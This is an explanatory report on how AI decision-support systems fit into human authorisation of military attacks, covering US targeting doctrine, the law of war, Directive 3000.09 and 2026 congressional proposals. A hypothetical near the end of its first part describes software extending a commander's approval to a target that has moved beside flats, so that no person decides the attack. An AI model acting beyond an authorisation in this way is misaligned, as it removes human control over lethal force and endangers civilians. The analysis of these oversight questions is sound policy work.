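# AI decision support in the human authorisation of lethal force and offensive cyber operations

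## What it means to authorise an attack

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or other means to it, and assess the result. During this process, a person with the authority to do so must approve the attack. This authorisation allows the attack to go ahead against a specified target, by specified means, and within a specified area and period. It also determines who is accountable for the attack afterwards.

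Software now does much of the work around that approval. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations by region, already use the Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform made by Palantir. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), governments spent most of a decade in diplomatic discussions about weapons that choose their own targets, and since 2023 they have widened them to systems that help people choose. These systems raise the question of which parts of a decision to attack a machine may perform, and whether the approval itself can be one of them. Any answer has to begin by separating the many decisions involved, which different people make over days or minutes.

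### The six phases of the US targeting cycle

A detailed public account of the process comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for US operations in which several services fight under one joint force commander. The Joint Staff has since revised it. When the US Air Force reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026 to match, it took in 50 revised definitions and added requirements on reducing civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), so some details of the 2018 text will have moved. That text sets out six phases, which may overlap and repeat:

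1. Commander's objectives, guidance and intent. The joint force commander sets priorities, lays down how forces must identify a target and what they may do to it, and names anyone who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf.
2. Target development and prioritisation. Analysts study the enemy's systems, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply, and pick out the parts whose loss would matter most. They keep an electronic folder on each candidate, and the staff sort the candidates into lists.
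3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists match weapons or non-lethal means to the vulnerable parts of each target and estimate the effects. One product is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm an attack will do to civilians and civilian objects.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment. The commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list of prioritised targets, and the staff send tasking orders to the units.
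5. Mission planning and force execution. Units plan in detail, confirm that the target is still where and what the file records, and attack.
6. Combat assessment. Staff estimate the damage, review how the weapons performed and what collateral damage they did, and recommend whether to attack again.

Every phase includes choices that shape the attack, though only the fourth has "decision" in its title. In phase 1, the commander decides who else may approve an attack. By phase 4, analysts have dropped most of the possible targets, and weapon specialists have narrowed the means of attack. A system used only in phases 2 and 3 can therefore have a large influence on the later approval.

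The Joint Chiefs of Staff class automation as "decision support technology" and urge commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, while maintaining due diligence in the analysis. They include cyberspace attacks in the same cycle, although these require different approvals.

### Who does what

Several acts in the cycle sound alike, and accounts of AI in targeting often run them together.

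Nominating a target means proposing it. Component commanders (those in charge of the air, land, sea and special operations forces), national agencies, supporting commands and the joint commander's own staff can all nominate targets. A nomination does not commit anyone to an attack, and even a place on the prioritised list does not guarantee one. The draft list may hold more targets than the force has aircraft and weapons for, in which case the staff draw a cut line through it.

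Commanders ask the intelligence agencies for a further opinion on some nominated targets, a step US doctrine calls vetting. It is optional, and meant for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that civilians may also use. The agencies' replies do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say vetting is meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty attached to a target, and that the agencies do not take on a share of the risk by doing it.

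The next step, target validation, is the check that a proposed target is what it is said to be and that forces may lawfully attack it. A validation board or similar body compares each candidate with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on the joint target list or, if they carry conditions such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult a particular agency first, on the restricted target list. The commander remains ultimately responsible for what goes on either list. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to a Pentagon manual's warning that careless validation can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. Validation does not give anyone permission to attack, and a validated target can stay on a list for a whole war without being attacked.

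The staff judge advocate, the military lawyer on the commander's staff, gives legal advice, but the commander makes the decision. The lawyer reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces for compliance, and interprets the law and the rules of engagement for the commander.

A planned attack is authorised when the joint force commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the task, approves the prioritised list of targets and the tasking orders follow. A target that turns up during operations needs separate approval, given after the target has been validated and staff have estimated the collateral damage. If the expected damage exceeds a threshold set for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Calculation may inform the decision, but where an attack may kill or injure non-combatants or damage their property, the Joint Chiefs of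 Staff's 2018 doctrine does not allow "a mechanistic or numeric process" or a casualty figure to settle the matter alone. The doctrine predates the current generation of AI systems.

The crew that receives the engagement order releases the weapon. They keep checking what they are about to attack until the moment of attack, because the facts may have changed since the approval. An authorisation permits an attack within its limits, and the crew cannot extend it to cover anything else. It does not oblige them to carry out an attack that has plainly become unlawful.

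### Planned attacks, urgent attacks and delegation

The time people have for all this varies widely. In deliberate targeting, staff work on targets they already know about. Some attacks are scheduled for a set hour, while others are "on call", meaning they are prepared but have no fixed time. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours of operations, and has six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. These steps mostly confirm earlier decisions if the target was planned, but if it was unexpected, people must decide whether to attack while carrying them out.

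"Time-sensitive" is a separate label that only the joint force commander can give, for targets so dangerous or so fleeting that they justify accepting more risk than usual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give as examples a vessel found carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, and an enemy leader whose location has just been discovered. Forces usually attack such targets dynamically, though they can also plan for them in advance. In the fastest cases a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, which shortens coordination and approval but does not eliminate the steps. The U.S. Air Force's 2026 revision reinforces the related view that dynamic targeting is a process rather than a type of mission.

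Time-sensitive targets can be attacked quickly because commanders make much of the decision beforehand. They decide which kinds of target count as time-sensitive, how much risk to civilians and to their own forces they will accept, and who may approve an attack. The person on the spot then answers a narrower question, roughly whether this object is one of those kinds and whether the conditions are met. Recognition software can help most with this question, but there is little time to check its output.

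Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack. A named commander holds it or delegates it. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving it to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crews. Pressure to move it further down the chain of command is growing. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, lists changes in the delegation of authority among the things European forces need for faster targeting, together with robust legal and ethical safeguards. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on joint fires likewise advises commanders to give clear guidance from the top and to empower subordinates. In each case authority passes from one person to another. The new holder has a rank and training, can ask questions, and can face discipline or trial. Software would have none of these attributes,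 so the routine delegation of authority between people is a weak argument that militaries could delegate it to a machine.

Rules of engagement limit everyone in this chain. They are a military's own orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. Political leaders and commanders use them to apply policy as well as law, so the rules can be stricter than the law but not more permissive. A US commander who finds them too restrictive can ask for supplemental measures, which grant additional authority for a mission.

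### The legal duties

Three duties from the law of war bear on every approval.

Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. To count as a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school becomes a military objective if enemy troops take up position inside it and may cease to be one when they leave, so a database entry that was correct last week can support an unlawful attack today. The United States reads "military action" broadly enough to include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, but many other states do not. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but it is often hard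 to judge from a sensor image whether their conduct meets that test.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Software can estimate expected deaths, with varying accuracy, but it cannot determine from that estimate whether the deaths would be excessive, because that depends on the value of the military advantage.

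Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions required of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack expected to cause excessive harm. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Forces must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless give US forces similar instructions,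 including on cancelling an attack when the intelligence proves faulty.

The wording "plan or decide" covers both the commander and the staff who build the target file and choose the weapon. These staff have duties of their own, and AI systems are mostly used for the tasks they carry out.

Lawyers usually measure these judgements against those of a reasonable commander. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the test for proportionality in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Commanders are therefore judged on the information available when they made the decision. A commander who relied on a careful estimate that later proved wrong has not necessarily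 broken the rule, though one who passed over an obvious reason for doubt may well have. If software selected and summarised the information, "reasonable use" would seem to include knowing something about how far to trust it.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises the people deciding on an attack but does not carry it out. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons uses much the same definition. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

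*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a SIPRI report by Blanchard and Bruun (2025), compares the two kinds of system using a simplified targeting cycle of four phases. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. Decision support can be used in almost any phase, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage, though Blanchard and Bruun think its use in setting overall objectives is still more aspiration than reality. More fundamentally, an autonomous weapon applies to a particular object a decision that people made earlier and in general terms, for instance about a type of target, whereas a decision-support system gives its output to a person, who makes the particular decision.

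An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will therefore attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it. The legal concerns also differ. With an autonomous weapon, the user assesses distinction and proportionality before switching it on, and that assessment may become outdated while the weapon operates. The concern with decision support is that users may rely so heavily on the output that they hardly make any assessment. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement both that the law lets people rely on automated tools to inform their judgements and that this reliance has limits. There is much less agreement on where those limits lie for decision support. It is also unclear how far such software falls under the duty in Article 36 of the same Protocol to review the legality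 of new weapons, means and methods of warfare.

The line between the two kinds of system is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A change of mode can move the US Patriot air defence missile system from one category to the other. In manual mode, an operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. Some experimental programmes also blur the line by connecting decision support directly to fire control, so that the software can aim a weapon at a target for its user. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which argues that each use of AI should be judged separately, describes another case, in which a weapon with only limited autonomy loses contact with its operator and completes the last stretch of the attack by itself.

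Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support may become a de facto autonomous weapon when operators approve whatever it proposes. They point to Habsora, or "the Gospel", which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets. Humans formally authorise the strikes, but the system is reportedly geared to move from recommendation to attack quickly and with little friction. Speed adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that policy should consider how a system is connected, who may authorise its use and on what conditions, and not just which category it belongs to. This seems right for authorisation, because a system's category is a poor guide to whether a person made the decision.

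### Five functions

It is more useful to ask what a system does in relation to an approval. There are five possibilities, and one product may do several of them:

- Informing: supplying facts, forecasts or estimates, such as a vehicle's location or the number of people likely to be in a building.
- Recommending: proposing a choice, such as which target to attack first or which weapon to use.
- Checking: comparing a proposed attack with a stated requirement, such as a no-strike list or a restriction in the rules of engagement. Software that assists target validation belongs here.
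- Validating an authorisation: confirming that an approval is genuine, that the person who gave it was entitled to, and that it covers the action proposed.
- Issuing an authorisation: deciding that the attack may go ahead.

The word "validation" causes confusion because it refers to two different checks. Target validation checks the target, whereas validating an authorisation checks the approval, which can be genuine even when the target is a mistake. The order of the list also indicates little about influence. A program that confirms a commander's identity may never change the outcome of an attack, while one that ranks targets may shape hundreds of attacks.

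Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked beside a warehouse outside a town. Software matches the film with earlier images, reports the launcher's position at 14:10 and estimates that four people are in the warehouse. It then moves from informing to recommending: it ranks the launcher above two supply trucks as a target and proposes attacking it with one small guided bomb. Another program checks the coordinates against the no-strike list and flags a clinic 300 metres away. An analyst confirms that the vehicle is a launcher, and a lawyer advises on the warehouse and the clinic. A colonel with delegated engagement authority weighs the possible deaths against the value of stopping the rockets, and approves an attack on this launcher, at this site, with one bomb of that type, before 15:00. The colonel's decision is the authorisation, and it covers only an attack within those limits.

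Before the order reaches the aircraft, software validates the authorisation by checking that the colonel approved the attack, that the colonel's delegation extends to attacks with this much expected harm, and that the target, bomb and time in the order match what was approved. The crew look once more and release the weapon at 14:40.

Suppose that at 14:35 the launcher moves two kilometres away and parks next to a block of flats. Software can report the move and recommend a new aimpoint. The validation should fail, because the colonel approved an attack at the old site, based on an estimate of four people in a warehouse. Someone with engagement authority has to decide again. If the software instead applied the earlier approval to the new site and sent the order on, it would have authorised the attack beside the flats itself, without any person deciding that the attack could go ahead.

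## What current rules let an AI system do

Whether a written rule would stop software from redirecting an attack, as in the rocket launcher example, depends partly on where the software runs. If it is part of a weapon, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies, and senior officials may have to approve the weapon before anyone uses it. If it runs in a headquarters and passes orders to a crew, the directive does not apply. The law of war, the rules of engagement and the limits of the commander's delegated authority still bind the people involved, but the United States has no equivalent directive for the software.

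A unit that plans to field a system should establish which text covers it, which functions that text permits, and what it leaves to commanders. It should also check the date of each text. During 2026 the president ordered a rewrite of the directive, the Joint Staff approved new targeting doctrine, and Congress negotiated over several competing provisions, so a summary that was accurate in January could be out of date by December.

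### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It requires that their design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions on force, and that the people who authorise, direct or operate them comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The 2023 version sets these main conditions for an autonomous weapon:

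- Testing must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it.
- It must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or seek further input from an operator.
- Operators must have training, and controls that they can readily understand.
- Lawyers must review it.
- Senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

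Weapons exempt from the senior approvals include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

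Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. It does not require a person to approve each engagement, and could hardly do so, because the directive allows autonomous weapons, which by definition engage targets without that approval. The Pentagon has described its position in stronger terms. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official gave an assurance that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may accurately describe current practice, but the 2023 text does not require it.

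### Why decision-support systems fall outside it

The directive governs weapon systems. Its scope clause excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that ranks targets or recommends which bomb to use does not apply force, so it needs none of the directive's tests or approvals, however many attacks it influences. A homing missile that attacks one target chosen by an operator must meet more of the directive's conditions than a program that produced the entire target list.

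Military practice has changed a lot since 2012. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, said that planners in the war with Iran asked AI what to attack and with which weapons, then had it assemble the steps of each attack, rather than only asking it how to attack targets they had already chosen. Members of a human planning staff have different kinds of expertise and check each other's work, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to see how an AI system has reached its decision. His concern is reasonable for a complete attack plan from a large model, but it goes too far for a simple tool, such as one that compares coordinates with a no-strike list, because staff can inspect the rule it applies.

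The same program can also fall outside the directive in one use and within it in another. The program that ranked the rocket launcher above two supply trucks is decision support when a staff officer reads its ranking on a screen. If a contractor later connects it to an armed drone and adds a mode in which the drone attacks the top-ranked vehicle unless an operator objects within 20 seconds, the combined system can select and engage a target without further human action. It then meets the definition of an autonomous weapon and needs the corresponding tests and reviews, even though nobody has changed the ranking software. A unit should therefore assess the assembled system in every mode it offers, and repeat the assessment whenever someone connects it to something new.

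People who work on the policy disagree about how much of it needs to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that updating the existing definitions would be enough. The approvals a fielding unit needs depend on these definitions, which may already have changed. Liang reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and NOTUS gave the deadline as early September. The order was part of a wider instruction to the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The unit should obtain the text in force and note its date before relying on any of the conditions listed above.

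The order alarmed some Democrats in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision would make it easier to kill people and so to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect testing to continue, but it is less reassuring about approvals, since a perfectly reliable weapon can carry out an attack that no one has decided on. Horowitz also wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law.

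### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine covers decision-support systems. The Joint Staff approved a new version in April 2026 but has not released it. Public knowledge of its contents comes from a Bloomberg report in June. According to *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a summary by the state-funded Russian outlet Life.ru, Bloomberg examined internal documents and found that AI is to have a more important role in choosing targets.

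The summary beneath the Russian headline does not support the headline's stronger claim that the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI. A larger role in choosing targets could mean more software in target development and prioritisation, where the 2018 doctrine already encouraged commanders to automate, without changing who approves the list. After the president's order, the Pentagon's public position was that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", as its official told NOTUS. That position does not settle which steps the software may perform, because a commander can be responsible for an approval that a machine issued.

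Joint doctrine is authoritative guidance, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. A unit with access to the April text should check whether the commander or a named delegate must still approve the prioritised list, and whether the text keeps the 2018 bar on settling questions of civilian harm by calculation alone. If both rules remain, a larger role for AI means more informing, recommending and checking. If either has gone, the change is much more serious than the reports suggest.

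### The House provision: section 1513, later section 1524

In May 2026, members of the House of Representatives moved to close the gap in the directive. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from its subcommittee on cyber and innovation, contained a section 1513 on "autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems". The provision is section 1524 in the bill that the full committee reported on 15 June.

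Section 1524 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the Secretary of Defense a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revised policies would have to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommending engagement. This would bring most of the software in phases 2 and 3 of the targeting cycle under written policy.

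The Pentagon would have to include, among other things:

- criteria that sort systems by mission, degree of autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use
- requirements for approval, oversight and authorised use that suit each category
- realistic arrangements for operators to intervene and override
- procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force
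- ways to field systems rapidly after a change to the software, model, data or operating context
- testing in proportion to the risk, and training in "calibrated reliance", which means trusting a system about as far as its performance justifies.

Existing operations could continue while the Pentagon did this work. The Pentagon would report its progress to Congress after 180 days. It would then report twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

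The section neither permits nor prohibits any of the five functions, because it leaves the Pentagon to decide what each category of system may do. The duty to identify who is responsible for authorising force comes closest to a limit. It seems to assume that a person gives the authorisation, but a unit could formally comply by naming a colonel who answers for approvals that software issues. "Validation" in the section means validating a system before use, not validating a target or an approval.

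Section 231 of the House bill dealt more directly with checking approvals. It proposed a pilot programme on technologies to strengthen the "authentication and attribution of human authorization for consequential actions". Such technology could handle much of the process of validating an authorisation.

### S. 4656

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, takes a more prescriptive approach. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it as S. 4656 on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services.

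The bill centres on a list of "high-consequence" uses of AI. These include support for lethal targeting, such as recommending targets and combining intelligence, and support for cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. Directive 3000.09 covers neither. Before the armed forces could use such a system on a real mission, an official no lower than an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. That official would first have to confirm that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, reviewed it for law and policy, and documented its intended missions, known limitations and ways of failing. The system would also need override procedures, fallback arrangements, monitoring after deployment, trained users and adequate logs.

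The Secretary of Defense would notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of each category of system, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would identify the accountable human decision-makers.

Section 4 is the part that matters most for authorisation. Under it, AI "may support analysis, prioritization, recommendations, automation, and other decision-support functions". It may not "substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force, on detention or in the other high-consequence uses. Each system would need a clearly identified decision-maker, or a chain of them, with enough authority for the risk involved. As appropriate to the system, these people would have:

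- a documented statement of the commander's intent and the limits of the mission
- training on what the system can do and how it fails
- the information needed to understand the basis of its significant outputs, "to the extent technically feasible"
- the authority and the practical ability to pause, override or shut it down
- a procedure for passing doubts and odd results to someone else for review.

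The bill would also require companies that supply the most capable AI models to report security incidents, such as the theft or tampering of a model, within 72 hours, and newly discovered vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. The Pentagon could not use AI to select nuclear targets or, with some exceptions, to track or profile people in the United States. It could not field autonomous weapons except for a few types, including supervised systems that defend a particular place or vessel against incoming attacks on a short timescale. The exempt types would still need a certificate from the Secretary. This ban, with its exceptions, would replace the directive's system of review and approval.

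### How the two provisions compare

The House provision would direct the Pentagon to write rules, whereas section 4 of S. 4656 would itself be a rule. Under section 4, a unit could use AI to inform, recommend and check, but not to issue an authorisation, because the section reserves that judgment for a person. It is less clear whether a unit could use software to validate an authorisation. A program that confirms a colonel's identity and compares the order with the approval seems to be permitted "automation". But deciding whether an approval for one building also covers its neighbour is a judgment about the use of force, which section 4 would require a person to make.

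The word "substitute" leaves the largest gap. If a commander approves 80 recommended targets in an hour and rejects none, every item on the list in section 4 may still be in place, because the commander has the rank, the training and a working "stop" button. Whether the software has substituted for the commander's judgment depends on what the commander considered, but the section sets no minimum time and no duty to look at evidence from outside the system. Explanations are also required only where "technically feasible", so the requirement is weakest for the most opaque models, where people most need explanations.

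Despite these gaps, an inspector could use section 4 to ask for the name of the decision-maker, the training record and proof that someone can stop the system in practice. Under the House provision, an inspector could ask similar questions only after the Pentagon had written its policy, and the answers would depend on how the Pentagon wrote it.

### What Congress had adopted by December 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee put AI rules into its defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Liang reported that these rules largely follow a different bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and include substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. However, NOTUS reported that Gillibrand is behind some of the committee bill's provisions. Similar wording in the committee's bill therefore does not prove that the committee adopted S.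 4656.

The committee's text would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. Systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work against adaptive enemies, although Liang noted that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Liang reads these details as elaborating the human judgment principle, while NOTUS found that the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like. Both are right, because the text describes the controls an operator must have but not what the operator must consider before using them.

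The legislative position on 8 December 2026 was as follows:

- S. 4656 was a stand-alone bill before the Senate Armed Services Committee. It had no legal force.
- The House had passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July. The Senate committee had reported S. 4784 in mid-June, and it was on the Senate calendar.
- Negotiators had agreed a compromise between the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's version. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that day in *Senate Armed Services Committee Releases NDAA Text*.
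- The House copy of the compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had a blank where the bill number goes. It was a proposal awaiting votes, not an act.

A provision in one of the June bills may not have survived the negotiations. The compromise's research title, for instance, has no section on authenticating human authorisation, although it keeps a neighbouring House pilot on data security for AI systems. Neither section 1524 nor section 4 of S. 4656 was law on that date, and neither has been confirmed to be in the compromise. Because section numbers change between versions, a unit should look for the wording itself and treat both provisions as proposals until it finds them in an enacted text.

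### The United Kingdom, NATO, Australia and China

Other governments mostly regulate this area through policy and statements of principle. A unit in a coalition may have to satisfy several governments' policies and principles at once.

The United Kingdom comes closest to a single rule for weapons and decision support. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, so it covers target-ranking tools as well as weapons. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks, and senior officers must take responsibility for its use. The ministry also opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". This position allows software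 to inform, recommend and check, but does not specify how much human involvement a particular approval needs.

NATO's six principles of responsible use, from 2021, also cover AI in general. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Humans must remain clearly responsible, and users must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not specify who or what performs each step of an authorisation. Each ally keeps its own rules of engagement and legal duties, so one ally's officers may have to make further checks before acting on a recommendation that another's could act on immediately.

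Australia's 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons describes its approach as a "system of control" with many layers, from legal review, design and testing through training and limits on use to evaluation after an attack. Under this approach, human control accumulates over the life of a weapon and does not depend on one person at the end. This is a sensible way to govern equipment but is less suited to authorisation, because good testing and training do not show that anyone considered the particular attack.

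China supports restricting autonomous weapons but defines the weapons to be restricted narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can evolve through its own learning beyond what humans expect. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, very few would qualify, and adding an off switch could take one out of the category. The paper does not cover software that advises a commander, so it gives little indication of what Chinese forces let such software do.

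### The UN talks and "meaningful human control"

Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. Its mandate was to develop elements of an instrument and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

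In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the group's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. They wanted an instrument that would secure meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, introduced that phrase to the debate in 2013. It usually means that a person understands how a weapon will behave, knows enough about the circumstances of the attack, and can limit where and for how long the weapon operates. This standard is stricter than "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows the level to be low.

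No treaty specific to autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026, though support for negotiations is wide. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed further work on the issue by 156 votes to 5. The United States and Russia, two of the states whose agreement would matter most, voted against.

A separate, newer process covers military AI more broadly, including decision support. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024 and later provided for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026, where delegations had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Neither process therefore adds to the law that already binds a unit fielding these systems. The draft text in the older, more advanced talks also would not cover most decision-support systems, because it concerns weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

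### The case for binding limits and the case against delay

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, has called since 2021 for new binding rules. These would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use. The ICRC argues that attackers have a duty to judge whether the harm will be excessive, and that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot do this. It also objects on ethical grounds to leaving decisions over life and death to sensors and software.

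Human Rights Watch reaches a similar position but puts more emphasis on accountability. If a weapon kills civilians in a way its operator could not have foreseen, a court may struggle to hold the operator or the manufacturer liable. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch both support a treaty that would ban weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over the rest. They consider voluntary principles too easy to reinterpret when a war makes them inconvenient. Recent US policy gives this view some support. Liang reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon in January 2026 to require that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. A government can change a policy more quickly than it can undo a statute or treaty.

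The case against slowing adoption rests partly on competition. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries bring into battle. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, accepted in Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI for planning and targeting needs oversight by Congress. But he worried that excessive controls would cause missed opportunities, and that lawmakers would be slow to loosen them as the systems improved. Governments that oppose a treaty add that existing law already governs every attack. Better software might also help forces comply with that law, for instance by noticing a clinic that a tired analyst overlooked.

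The strength of these arguments depends on the rule. Requiring months of testing can delay a useful tool, and Bender's concern about outdated restrictions applies to that requirement with some force. Requiring a person with engagement authority to approve each attack, or each defined set of attacks, delays very little, because software could still search, rank, estimate and check at full speed. The approval rule would mainly hinder attacks that have to happen faster than a person can decide, such as intercepting an incoming missile, and both the directive and S. 4656 already make exceptions for defensive systems of that kind.

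The campaigners' proposed ban on weapons that choose people as targets would not affect a headquarters where officers approve a machine's list of people without examining it. The House provision and S. 4656 are less ambitious than a treaty, but they would apply there.

### The texts against the five functions

The table shows how each text applies to decision-support software used in authorising an attack. "Not covered" means the text does not regulate that function in such software, so other law and orders apply. Several entries are interpretations of general wording, and a unit should take legal advice before relying on them.

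| Text and status | Informing | Recommending | Checking | Validating an authorisation | Issuing an authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version (rewrite ordered June 2026) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered in software alone; a weapon that engages by itself needs tests and reviews |
| Joint targeting doctrine, 2018 (revised April 2026) | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged | No specific rule | Reserved for the commander or a delegate |
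| Joint targeting doctrine, April 2026 (unreleased) | Larger role for AI reported | Larger role for AI reported | No public wording | No public wording | No public wording |
| House bill, section 1524, formerly 1513 (proposal) | Pentagon to write policy | Pentagon to write policy | Pentagon to write policy if it materially influences decisions | Unclear | No express ban; a responsible human must be identifiable |
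| S. 4656, section 4 (proposal) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted for routine matching; a person must make any judgment on force | Prohibited |
| Senate committee bill, S. 4784 (proposal) | Permitted with controls | Permitted with controls | Permitted with controls | No specific rule | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" required |
| UK JSP 936 (in force as policy) | Permitted after risk assessment | Permitted after risk assessment | Permitted after risk assessment | No specific rule | No specific rule; human responsibility required |
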